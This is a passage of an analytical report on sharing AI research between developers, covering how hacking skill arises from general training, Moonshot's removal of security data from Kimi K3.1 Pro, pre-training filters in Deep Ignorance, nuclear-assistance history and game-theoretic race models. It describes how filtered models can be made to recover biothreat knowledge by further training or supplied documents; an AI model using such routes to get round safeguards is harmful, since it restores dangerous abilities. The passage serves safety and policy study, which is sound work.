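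Specific skill therefore doesn't explain all of the other half of the variation. The general half could also be somewhat overstated, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the scores look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI has also compared how different tests rank the same models. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order. It is 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. These figures depend a lot on which models are included. A model from 2019 will score below one from 2025 on almost any test, but tests may disagree about models released within a few months of each other, as those of a leader and a close follower usually are.

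Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the pattern. Models may have one underlying ability that governs how well they do at everything. Or they may have many unrelated abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both would produce similar scores, but the effects of a transfer would be very different. If there is one underlying ability, anything that raises it also makes the recipient's models better at hacking. If the abilities are unrelated, a rival that learned a better way to train for mathematics would still have to do all the work of improving its models at hacking.

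The evidence is mixed. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence that abilities are unrelated, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training tasks, which they would need less if all abilities improved together. But when Surge AI trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on office work such as spreadsheets and web research, with no coding tasks, the model's scores on software engineering tests rose. Surge AI sells training data and has a commercial interest in showing that its data has wide benefits, but the result is plausible because planning and tool use should help with both spreadsheets and code.

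Safety tests have the same problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. A transferred result labeled as safety research may likewise mostly make the recipient's models more capable.

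### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known example of a model that seems to have gained a dangerous skill from general progress. Anthropic did not train it on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its security skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

That account describes what Anthropic set out to do. Any large collection of code and technical writing includes descriptions of past attacks and their fixes, so Mythos Preview must have learned from some security material. How much this mattered is unclear. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a second version without that material.

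On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The index mostly tests the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The model's lead in finding flaws is less clear, so even two closely related hacking skills can improve at different rates.

A jump like this in one skill can come from steady general improvement as well as from special training. An attack often succeeds only if many steps in a row go right. If a model gets each of ten steps right 70% of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. If general training raises its reliability to 90% per step, it completes the attack about 35% of the time, a twelvefold increase, without having learned anything new about security.

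Consistent with this, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 trails the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in staying reliable over long operations and recovering from setbacks. A follower that learned a better way to train models for long tasks of any kind would be working on that weakness.

The Decoder suggested another explanation for Kimi K3's weak hacking scores, that Moonshot had distilled American models. This is somewhat plausible because closed models often refuse to help with attacks, so a model trained on their outputs would see few examples of that help. If so, distillation may transfer general skill without transferring much of a dangerous skill. But The Decoder also reported that Kimi K3 was far behind in mathematics, which closed models don't refuse to teach, so refusals can't be the full explanation.

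### What Moonshot removed and what remained

Moonshot fixed most of the weakness within about three months, whatever its cause. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with far more post-training across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking skill to security content in the general data used between pre-training and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Maier says that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which seems to give Moonshot slightly too much credit, given that the training included security tasks.

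For the public release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared this model with a version that had received the full training. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own choosing on the target.

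Most of the scores below come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The GLM-5.3 score comes from ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
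| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 19 |

Training with the security material raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, while training without it raised the score by 47.7 points, or 83% as much. In log-odds, which account for gains getting harder near the top, the filtered model kept 73% of the improvement. On the face of it, about three quarters of the new hacking ability came from general training. Filtering looks more effective when measured by failure rate, because the filtered model fails on 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%.

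These shares are very rough. All five scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which suggests that the test has only 21 tasks. If so, removing the security material lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. Kimi K3 and the filtered model would differ by ten tasks, which is much less likely to be chance. The test therefore provides decent evidence that general training made the model much better at hacking, but very little evidence of how much the security material added.

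This comparison may also overstate the effect of general skill. Moonshot removed security material only from the later stages of training, so the model probably kept whatever it had learned about security in pre-training. The filter may also have missed some security content. A lot of ordinary programming practice, such as tracing why a program crashes, is close to what an attacker does.

The released model also did well on an outside test. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32% in the government tests. The testers and set-ups were different, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the score more than doubled even though Moonshot was trying to limit this skill in K3.1 Pro.

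Without Moonshot's own comparison, outsiders would have had trouble telling whether the removal had any effect. The scores below, in percent, are from the table ITHome published. ExploitGym is another test of the ability to develop attacks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | Terminal-Bench-Science | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 68.1 | 100 | 42.4 |
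| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4 | 63.3 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9 | 40.0 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7 | 38.1 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.8 | 8.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro seems oddly bad at hacking depends on which test is used to measure general capability. It is almost level with the best model on the coding test but fourth of the five at developing attacks, as if Moonshot had removed a good deal of specific skill. The science test shows no such mismatch, because it ranks the five models in the same order as both hacking tests. As Maier points out, the competitors' scores also come from a mixture of public rankings, other companies' reports and Moonshot's own runs.

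### Filtering before the model learns

A cleaner experiment would remove the dangerous material before training the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, all with the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Any difference between the models should therefore come from what the filter removed.

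The filter has two stages. It first searches every document for words on a list that an AI model compiled from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents needed no further check. If a document contains two or more listed words, a small AI model that O'Brien and colleagues trained to recognise dangerous content decides whether to keep it. The second stage matters because plenty of harmless medical writing mentions pathogens.

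O'Brien and colleagues tried a strong version of the filter that skipped the second stage and removed 8 to 9% of all documents. A weaker version used the second stage for the last 50 billion tokens of training and removed about 5% of the documents in that portion. The second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology that is not dangerous in itself. They trained the models only until the unfiltered one got about half the questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing. The filtered models did much worse on these questions, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

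They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on biothreat-related text. Safeguards that developers add to open-weight models after the original training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. That is a big improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and a determined attacker could use more.

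Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could use the missing facts when given them, as a search tool might do. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined extra training with supplied documents. A model with stronger general skills would presumably make better use of such documents, so filtering would protect less as models improve.

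Dangerous biology seems easier to filter out of training data than hacking because much of the danger depends on specific facts. Researchers learn from experiments how each mutation affects a virus, and a model that wasn't trained on the results is unlikely to work them out. Hacking depends more on skills such as reading unfamiliar code, testing guesses and persisting after a failure. Developers train those skills because customers pay for them, and any filter that removed them would also make the model worse at programming.

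Specific training material still improves hacking ability somewhat. *Cyber-Zero* used a language model to turn published accounts of how people had solved hacking contests into step-by-step practice examples. Training on these raised scores by up to 13.1 percentage points on three contest tests, and a model with 32 billion parameters matched DeepSeek-V3-0324, which is many times larger. A developer with a weak base model can evidently close some of the gap with the right examples, at least in contests, which are shorter and tidier than real attacks.

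The contrast between biology and hacking may be weaker than these experiments suggest. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a small model's training data from the start, while Moonshot filtered a very large model's data near the end. A large model trained with no security material at all might score much more than 9.5 points lower on hacking. Late filtering might also work badly for biology, because the model would already have been trained on the papers. An experiment that filtered both subjects at both stages could settle this, but training even one frontier model from scratch would be very expensive.

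### Which results separate best and worst

Facts and data that concern a single dangerous task are the easiest to separate. A developer could publish a training method but withhold its collection of worked attacks, and the recipient would have to do the specific step on its own. Withholding helps only if the recipient can't get equivalent material elsewhere, but the Cyber-Zero examples started from accounts that anyone can read.

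Filtering training data is more useful when others obtain a model than when they learn how to train one. Someone who downloads a filtered model has to put the missing knowledge back, whereas a rival that learns the training recipe chooses its own data and can leave out the filter. The results of *Deep Ignorance* are therefore encouraging for open-weight releases but provide little evidence about what a competent follower would do with a leader's research.

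General and specific effects are hardest to separate for general training methods. A more efficient network design reduces the compute needed for every kind of training, including training in hacking. A reinforcement-learning method that teaches a model to check its work and recover from mistakes also helps with hacking, since an attacker needs a model to do both. The safeguards on the leader's service do not limit a rival that has copied the method.

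Practice tasks for programming are somewhere in between. A developer can leave out the ones openly about security, as Moonshot did, but the recipient's models would still get better at hacking by training on the rest. How much better probably depends on how good they already are. If they fail at most steps of an attack, the recipient may gain little at first, and then a lot once they become reliable enough to finish one.

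Safety research varies widely in how far its safety benefits can be separated from gains in general capability. A filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built is about as separable as a result can be, because the recipient learns how to make a model that knows less about one subject, without improving the model's other abilities. A method that makes models more accurate or better at following complicated instructions may reduce some risks, but it also gives the recipient a more capable model.

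## What nuclear assistance shows about general help and weapons programmes

States have helped each other with nuclear research for much longer than with AI research, and both kinds of research have ordinary and dangerous uses. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) counts more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. Some of the recipients later tried to build nuclear weapons, but most did not. Political scientists who have compared the two groups disagree about whether the civilian help made any difference. There is stronger evidence that help with the steps closest to a bomb matters.

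### The step between a reactor and a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Obtaining it is the hardest part of building a weapon, according to Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009). Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. An enrichment plant raises that share to 2 or 3% for a power reactor. A practical warhead needs at least 80%, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant extracts it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium are enough for a basic weapon.

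Enrichment and reprocessing are roughly the steps specific to weapons, while reactors, trained scientists and heavy industry are the general base. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2025) considers these two processes the key risk in civilian programmes, and recommends encouraging states to buy their fuel abroad so that they don't need their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. But the two categories overlap. In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann points out that a country able to enrich uranium for reactors would not find it much harder to enrich it for weapons.

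Even hospital equipment can be useful to a weapons programme. Lithotripters, which break up kidney stones, contain a precise electronic switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998 Iraq aroused suspicion by ordering several lithotripters with 120 extra switches as "spare parts", but the extra switches never arrived.

### Help with the hardest step

Kroenig studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to find out whether sensitive assistance made them more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Sensitive assistance meant help designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve countries received it. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

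In 1958 Israel had little more than an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. By 1965 France had built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, given it a weapon design and trained its scientists. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. When China helped Pakistan with enrichment in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Their experience was valuable because engineers new to the work often struggle to keep enrichment centrifuges, which spin at about 300 metres per second, from crashing.

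Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates a country's risk of acquiring a weapon in a given year if it doesn't have one yet. The model controls for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade. Its coefficient for sensitive help is 2.093, so a country that had received such help had about 8.1 times (e^2.093) the risk of a similar country that had not. The table compares this result with two other versions of the analysis and gives 95% ranges calculated from Kroenig's standard errors.

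| Countries compared | Number of countries | Risk with sensitive help, relative to without | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 156 | 8.1 times | 2.3 to 28 |
| Only those with a weapons programme | 18 | 4.4 times | 1.1 to 17 |
| Recipients matched with similar non-recipients | 48 | 12.8 times | 1.7 to 96 |

The ranges are wide because so few countries acquired weapons. The result holds if any one of China, Israel or Pakistan is dropped, but loses statistical significance if two are. So help with the specific step probably matters, but it is hard to tell whether it doubles the risk or multiplies it by twenty.

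General industrial strength had an even larger estimated effect. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of countries below that threshold. Industrially weak recipients can also fail despite a lot of specific help. Pakistan supplied Libya with enrichment technology and a weapon design, but Libya had not built a weapon when it agreed to give up its programme. Kroenig cites the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who argues that recipients without hands-on experience struggle even with help. Cohen and Levinthal would probably have predicted Libya's failure from its low absorptive capacity.

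Governments that export nuclear technology now restrict help with specific steps, such as enrichment and reprocessing, much more than general help, such as selling reactors. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that agree on common rules, continued to sell reactors. But the Carnegie Endowment (2013) found that in over three decades they had almost never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a country that lacked it, and that the only countries to start such programmes in that time did so in secret.

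### Help with ordinary nuclear work

Fuhrmann thinks that reactor sales are dangerous too. *Spreading Temptation* finds that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argues that such help creates expertise and a nuclear bureaucracy, which together make a weapons programme more tempting to a government and easier to carry out.

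Four critics responded in the *Correspondence* section of the same journal, *International Security* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), and Fuhrmann also contributed to the exchange. Kroenig had already reported contrary evidence in a footnote to *Importing the Bomb*, which tested whether foreign help with building any research or power reactor made a country more likely to acquire a weapon. The estimated effect was negative in every version of the test and statistically significant in some. Kroenig suggests that countries may be accepting the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, giving up weapons in return for civilian help.

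The two results may differ partly because Fuhrmann counted agreements while Kroenig recorded whether a country had ever received help with a reactor. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. A government may sign many agreements because it is very interested in nuclear technology, so the count could partly measure its interest rather than the help it received.

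The IAEA also gives technical help directly, through the most widely available programme of nuclear assistance. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) found that states receiving this help with the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to seek weapons. Because the fuel cycle is the part of civilian nuclear work closest to making a bomb, the finding fits Kroenig's view at least as well as Fuhrmann's.

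Miller studied power reactors rather than agreements, using yearly data for each country from 1954 to 2000. The table shows how often countries began seeking weapons. The numbers of programmes started are calculated from Miller's percentages.

| Power reactors in the country | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
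| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

If reactors under construction count, countries with a nuclear energy programme were about two and a half times as likely to start seeking weapons. But this is based on four cases, including Iran, which had suspended work on its reactor when its weapons programme began. After controlling for wealth and industry, Miller found that countries with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine main models, the estimated effect of an energy programme was negative, and it was not statistically significant in any of them.

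Only 15 programmes were started, so Miller's tests could easily miss a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges. They are decent evidence that reactors don't commonly lead to weapons, but they don't rule out a 40% increase.

An energy programme made little difference to success either. Of the nine countries that pursued weapons while they had an energy programme, four acquired them, compared with three of the eight without. North Korea is counted among the eight, but it is hard to classify because a foreign consortium briefly worked on power reactors there. Counting it as having a programme changes the success rates to 50% with a programme and 29% without. One country can change the result this much because there are only 17 cases.

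### Why a reactor might hold a weapons programme back

Miller accepts that reactors make weapons technically easier to build, but argues that they also create two political obstacles.

Reactors and foreign contracts bring scrutiny because they give intelligence agencies something to watch. In 60 declassified American assessments of countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time if the country had power reactors operating or under construction, and 52% of the time if it did not. They were not much more accurate about countries with reactors, because they overestimated those programmes more often (48% against 15%). The declassified assessments may also be unrepresentative. Countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions more often if they had an energy programme (in 29% of years, against 9% for those without one).

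The other obstacle is dependence on imports. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Taiwan started a nuclear energy programme in the 1970s, shortly after it had begun work on a weapon. When its officials discussed in 1977 how to respond to American pressure over the weapon, most said that Taiwan had to accept the demands, because nuclear plants would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

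Sweden designed its energy programme partly to prepare for a weapon. By 1963 its officials had found that reactors running on American enriched uranium made more financial sense, but that fuel came with American inspections. Miller says these are fairly easy cases for the argument, because both countries were friendly with the United States and had other reasons to give way.

Hymans (2011) argues from a study of Yugoslavia that civilian cooperation may often seriously hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. But India, Pakistan and South Africa all used their civilian energy programmes to justify building plants that later supplied material for weapons.

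### Who asks for help and who gets it

All these studies have a selection problem, because countries don't receive nuclear help at random. Suppose that 10 of 100 countries want a nuclear weapon and will start a programme with or without help. Eight of those 10 seek civilian help because it might be useful, 32 of the other 90 also seek it, and all 40 receive it. Then 8 of the 40 recipients start a weapons programme, or 20%, compared with 2 of the 60 other countries, or about 3%. Recipients are six times as likely to start one, even though the help had no effect.

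Fuhrmann's dissertation found that the problem is real, since states pursuing weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology and states that had legally committed not to acquire them were less likely to. Suppliers also favour allies and countries with which they share an enemy. Having an enemy is a reason to want a weapon, so a supplier may unintentionally pick the countries most likely to build one. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* combines statistics with case studies, which can show whether a country wanted weapons before it received help. Some doubt remains about the size of the effect. The same doubt applies to Brown and Kaplow's result, because a government that wants a weapon has a reason to ask the IAEA for fuel-cycle projects in particular.

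Kroenig dealt with selection more directly, by matching countries that had received sensitive help with countries that had not but were similar in wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political systems and trade. Kroenig could not match them on how badly their leaders wanted a weapon. The comparison among the 18 countries with weapons programmes partly addresses this, because all of them wanted one to some degree. The estimated effect among the 18 is about half as large as in the full sample, though the ranges overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. Suppliers may still have chosen the most determined or capable of the 18. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, found that suppliers gave sensitive help for strategic reasons rather than for money.

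Miller controlled for many of the same factors and recorded reactors a year before a weapons programme could start, so that the programme could not be the reason for building them. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a government may plan a weapon for years before it takes steps that count as starting a programme.

Selection could also make reactors look safer than they are. A government determined to build a weapon in secret has reason to avoid the attention a nuclear energy programme brings, and Israel and Syria both pursued weapons without one. Miller counts this as part of how reactors restrain proliferation. But a low rate of weapons programmes among countries with reactors then partly reflects which countries chose to build them, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a supplier sold a reactor to a country that wanted a bomb.

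### Limits of the comparison with AI

Fissile material is a physical bottleneck for nuclear weapons because a state has to make or obtain kilograms of it. Inspectors can visit a declared plant and measure how much is there. A research result can be copied easily, and the copy leaves inspectors no material to measure. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI because they are physical objects that inspectors could count. But the same chips can train a model for office work or for cyberattacks, whereas uranium enriched to 90% is enriched far more than a power station needs.

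Even the nuclear bottleneck is harder to monitor than it seems. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run centrifuges with little risk of discovery. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

The political restraints that Miller describes depend on large buildings and continuing imports. A developer that has learned a better training method can keep using it without the sender's cooperation, and already has data centres for its ordinary work. The weak connection between reactors and weapons is therefore little reason to think that general AI research is safe to share.

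Nuclear weapons also require a government to decide to build them, and researchers can date the start of a programme from that decision or from the first work that only a weapon would need. Getting better at generating nuclear power doesn't by itself produce a bomb. But Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill seems to have come mostly from general training, and a study of AI transfers limited to deliberate weapons programmes would miss cases like this.

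## How a narrower gap changes safety spending in models of a race

When a follower learns a leader's methods, the gap between them narrows, and both may change how much they spend on safety. Much of the work on this question uses game theory. The models produce opposite results, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much luck matters, whether a developer can wait and learn, and what a follower can do while behind.

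Most of these models let the gap vary but don't include transfer, so applying them to a transfer means assuming that the transfer narrows the gap and changes nothing else.

### A race that the fastest team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents probably the simplest of these models. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

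A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it ranges from 0 to 1. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is D ahead of the next team, the follower. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower has two options:

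- stay behind, which is worth (1 − e)s
- overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which is worth almost s − D

Staying behind is at least as good if (1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so:

winner's safety level = the smaller of 1 and D/e

This matches the formula in the paper. The game also has equilibria with lower safety levels, down to D, in which the follower is prepared to take a risk that it would regret if it won. Halving the lead halves the safety level in these equilibria too.

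The table shows what happens when e is 0.8 and a transfer cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.2.

| | Lead of 0.4 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Follower's safety level | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance of disaster | 50% | 75% |

Suppose full safety takes ten months of extra work, so that a lead of 0.4 is four months. If the follower plans to spend one month on safety, the leader can spend five: its four-month lead plus the follower's one month. After the transfer, the lead is two months and the follower plans to spend half a month, so the leader spends two and a half months.

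The result depends a lot on how long full safety takes, and nobody knows whether one month or two years is closer to the truth. If it took one month, which is scaling01's guess for the delay from American developers' extra testing, a leader four months ahead could achieve full safety and stay ahead, even if a transfer halved its lead. If it took two years, the leader would choose a safety level of about 0.21 with a four-month lead and 0.10 with a two-month lead.

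A transfer to a team that stays in third place makes no difference here, because only the gap between the top two matters. But a transfer that brings new teams into the race makes it more dangerous. If e is 0.8 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that sharing discoveries could build trust and so reduce enmity. A transfer that halves the lead leaves safety unchanged if it also halves enmity, e, which seems a lot to expect from one transfer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds another way to make losing less painful, a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits. If the winner gives away half, and the firms consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.5.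 The leader's safety level after the transfer is then 0.4 instead of 0.25.

### A follower that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that catching up can make a follower more careful. In its model, two states compete to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in each round. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely.

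A simplified calculation shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability r. Winning instead of losing is worth e to it, and a disaster is worse than losing by 1 − e. It therefore gambles if:

w × e > r × (1 − e)

The table applies this to three invented followers.

| Follower | Chance of winning (w) | Chance of disaster (r) | Enmity (e) | w × e | r × (1 − e) | Gambles? |
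|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and capable | 30% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Less hostile, capable | 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.08 | No |
| Hostile but weak | 2% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.02 | No |

Suppose the hostile and capable follower catches up. It now understands the technology better, so it can deploy an equally powerful version with, say, a 1% chance of disaster instead of 10%. If it does so without moving on to something more powerful, the shared risk falls. The other two followers deployed nothing while they were behind, but they may start once they catch up, which would raise the shared risk.

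Stafford and colleagues prove a similar result for their full model, in which a follower that waits might still catch up. Under certain conditions on the other risks, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie only if enmity and the power of the follower's technology are both high enough. The leader may also behave differently, since it has a reason to deploy first and end the race if it expects a reckless follower to deploy soon. Calculations with three states, or with no perfectly safe level of knowledge, give broadly similar results. They are all best cases, though, because the paper uses the equilibrium with the least risk when the model has several.

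A small transfer could therefore be worse than either a large one or none. It might give a hostile follower that had no hope of winning a reason to gamble, while a larger one would bring it level with the leader. Stafford and colleagues think other countries might reduce the danger in some cases by helping a follower catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead, but that reducing enmity may well work better.

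The benefit of catching up also depends on what the follower learns. In this model, a state that gains knowledge can build more powerful versions and deploy a given version more safely. A follower that obtains only a training recipe or a finished model might gain the power without learning how to deploy it more safely. In the simplified calculation, this could raise the weak follower's chance of winning from 2% to 30% while leaving its chance of disaster at 10%, and it would then start to gamble.

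### Why the two models disagree

In the Armstrong model, the follower never builds its AI. It only puts pressure on the leader, and can apply more when it is closer. In the Stafford model, either side can deploy first, so the follower's own carelessness is part of the danger, and catching up can reduce it.

The models also give very different results when the competitors are level. In the Armstrong model, either team can then be sure of winning by being slightly less safe than the other, so they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. In the Stafford model, a state has to accept a much larger risk of disaster to improve its odds of winning, and it still can't be sure of winning. Two level states may both decide that the extra risk isn't worth it, particularly if they expect to understand the technology better soon.

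AI developers resemble the Stafford model in one important way, in that followers release powerful models while still behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some support, reporting a laboratory race in which falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. But the Stafford result requires a follower that is hostile enough, capable enough and able to learn caution from what it receives, while the Armstrong result requires only a leader that worries about being overtaken.

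### Luck and what rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the Armstrong model. Performance is still capability minus safety, but the side with the better performance is now only more likely to win:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

The number m measures how decisive a performance lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning if m is 2, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m becomes very large, luck stops affecting who wins and the leader's safety level approaches D/e. When m is small, cutting safety does little to improve a side's chances, so both sides are usually safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues think m is small in early research, because nobody yet knows which approach will work.

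A lead can also protect safety when luck affects who wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar equation for two countries that each choose between racing and pausing. With the uncertainty in that equation set at 0.1, racing against a country that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82% when the two start level. For a country that starts 0.3 ahead, racing raises the chance only from 95% to 99%. A transfer that removed most of that lead would give the leader a much stronger reason to race.

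What rivals know about each other matters as well. Suppose there are two teams, e is 0.8, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average chances of disaster:

- 37.5% if no team knows any capability, including its own
- 63% if each team knows only its own
- 59% if both teams know both

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is at least as safe when neither side knows anything about capabilities, including its own, as when they know more. Learning a rival's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous, because two sides that discover they are far apart compete less, while two that discover they are close cut safety sharply. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

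The route of a transfer therefore matters. A leader that publishes a method narrows the gap and also shows rivals roughly how advanced it is. After a theft, the leader may not know that the gap has changed. In the earlier example, a leader that is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a theft secretly cuts the lead to 0.2, the leader doesn't adjust, and the follower can win with a safety level of just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70%, slightly lower than the 75% with an open transfer, but the thief ends up with the AI.

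Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that rush. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 showed both sides that they were close, and the United States sped up its programme. These cases make the mechanism plausible but are weak evidence for it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

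The danger grows if both sides can cause a disaster, for example because each runs risky tests during the race. Each side then benefits less from its own caution. If e is 0.8, neither side knows any capabilities, and the two sides' precautions count equally, each side chooses a safety level 40% lower than it would if only the winner's precautions counted. A transfer that lets a follower run dangerous tests could therefore reduce the leader's safety spending as well.

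### When a leader waits for its follower

Safety spending includes delaying development, and a narrower gap can make a leader more willing to delay. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The race has no finish line, and a firm that falls behind earns less but stays in business.

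Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, the follower races until it draws level, while the leader slows down or stops when it benefits from doing so. Once level, both firms develop at the speed of safety research, unless they are already too far ahead of it. Which pattern can last depends on the danger h, the rate α at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and the rate β at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows.

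- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
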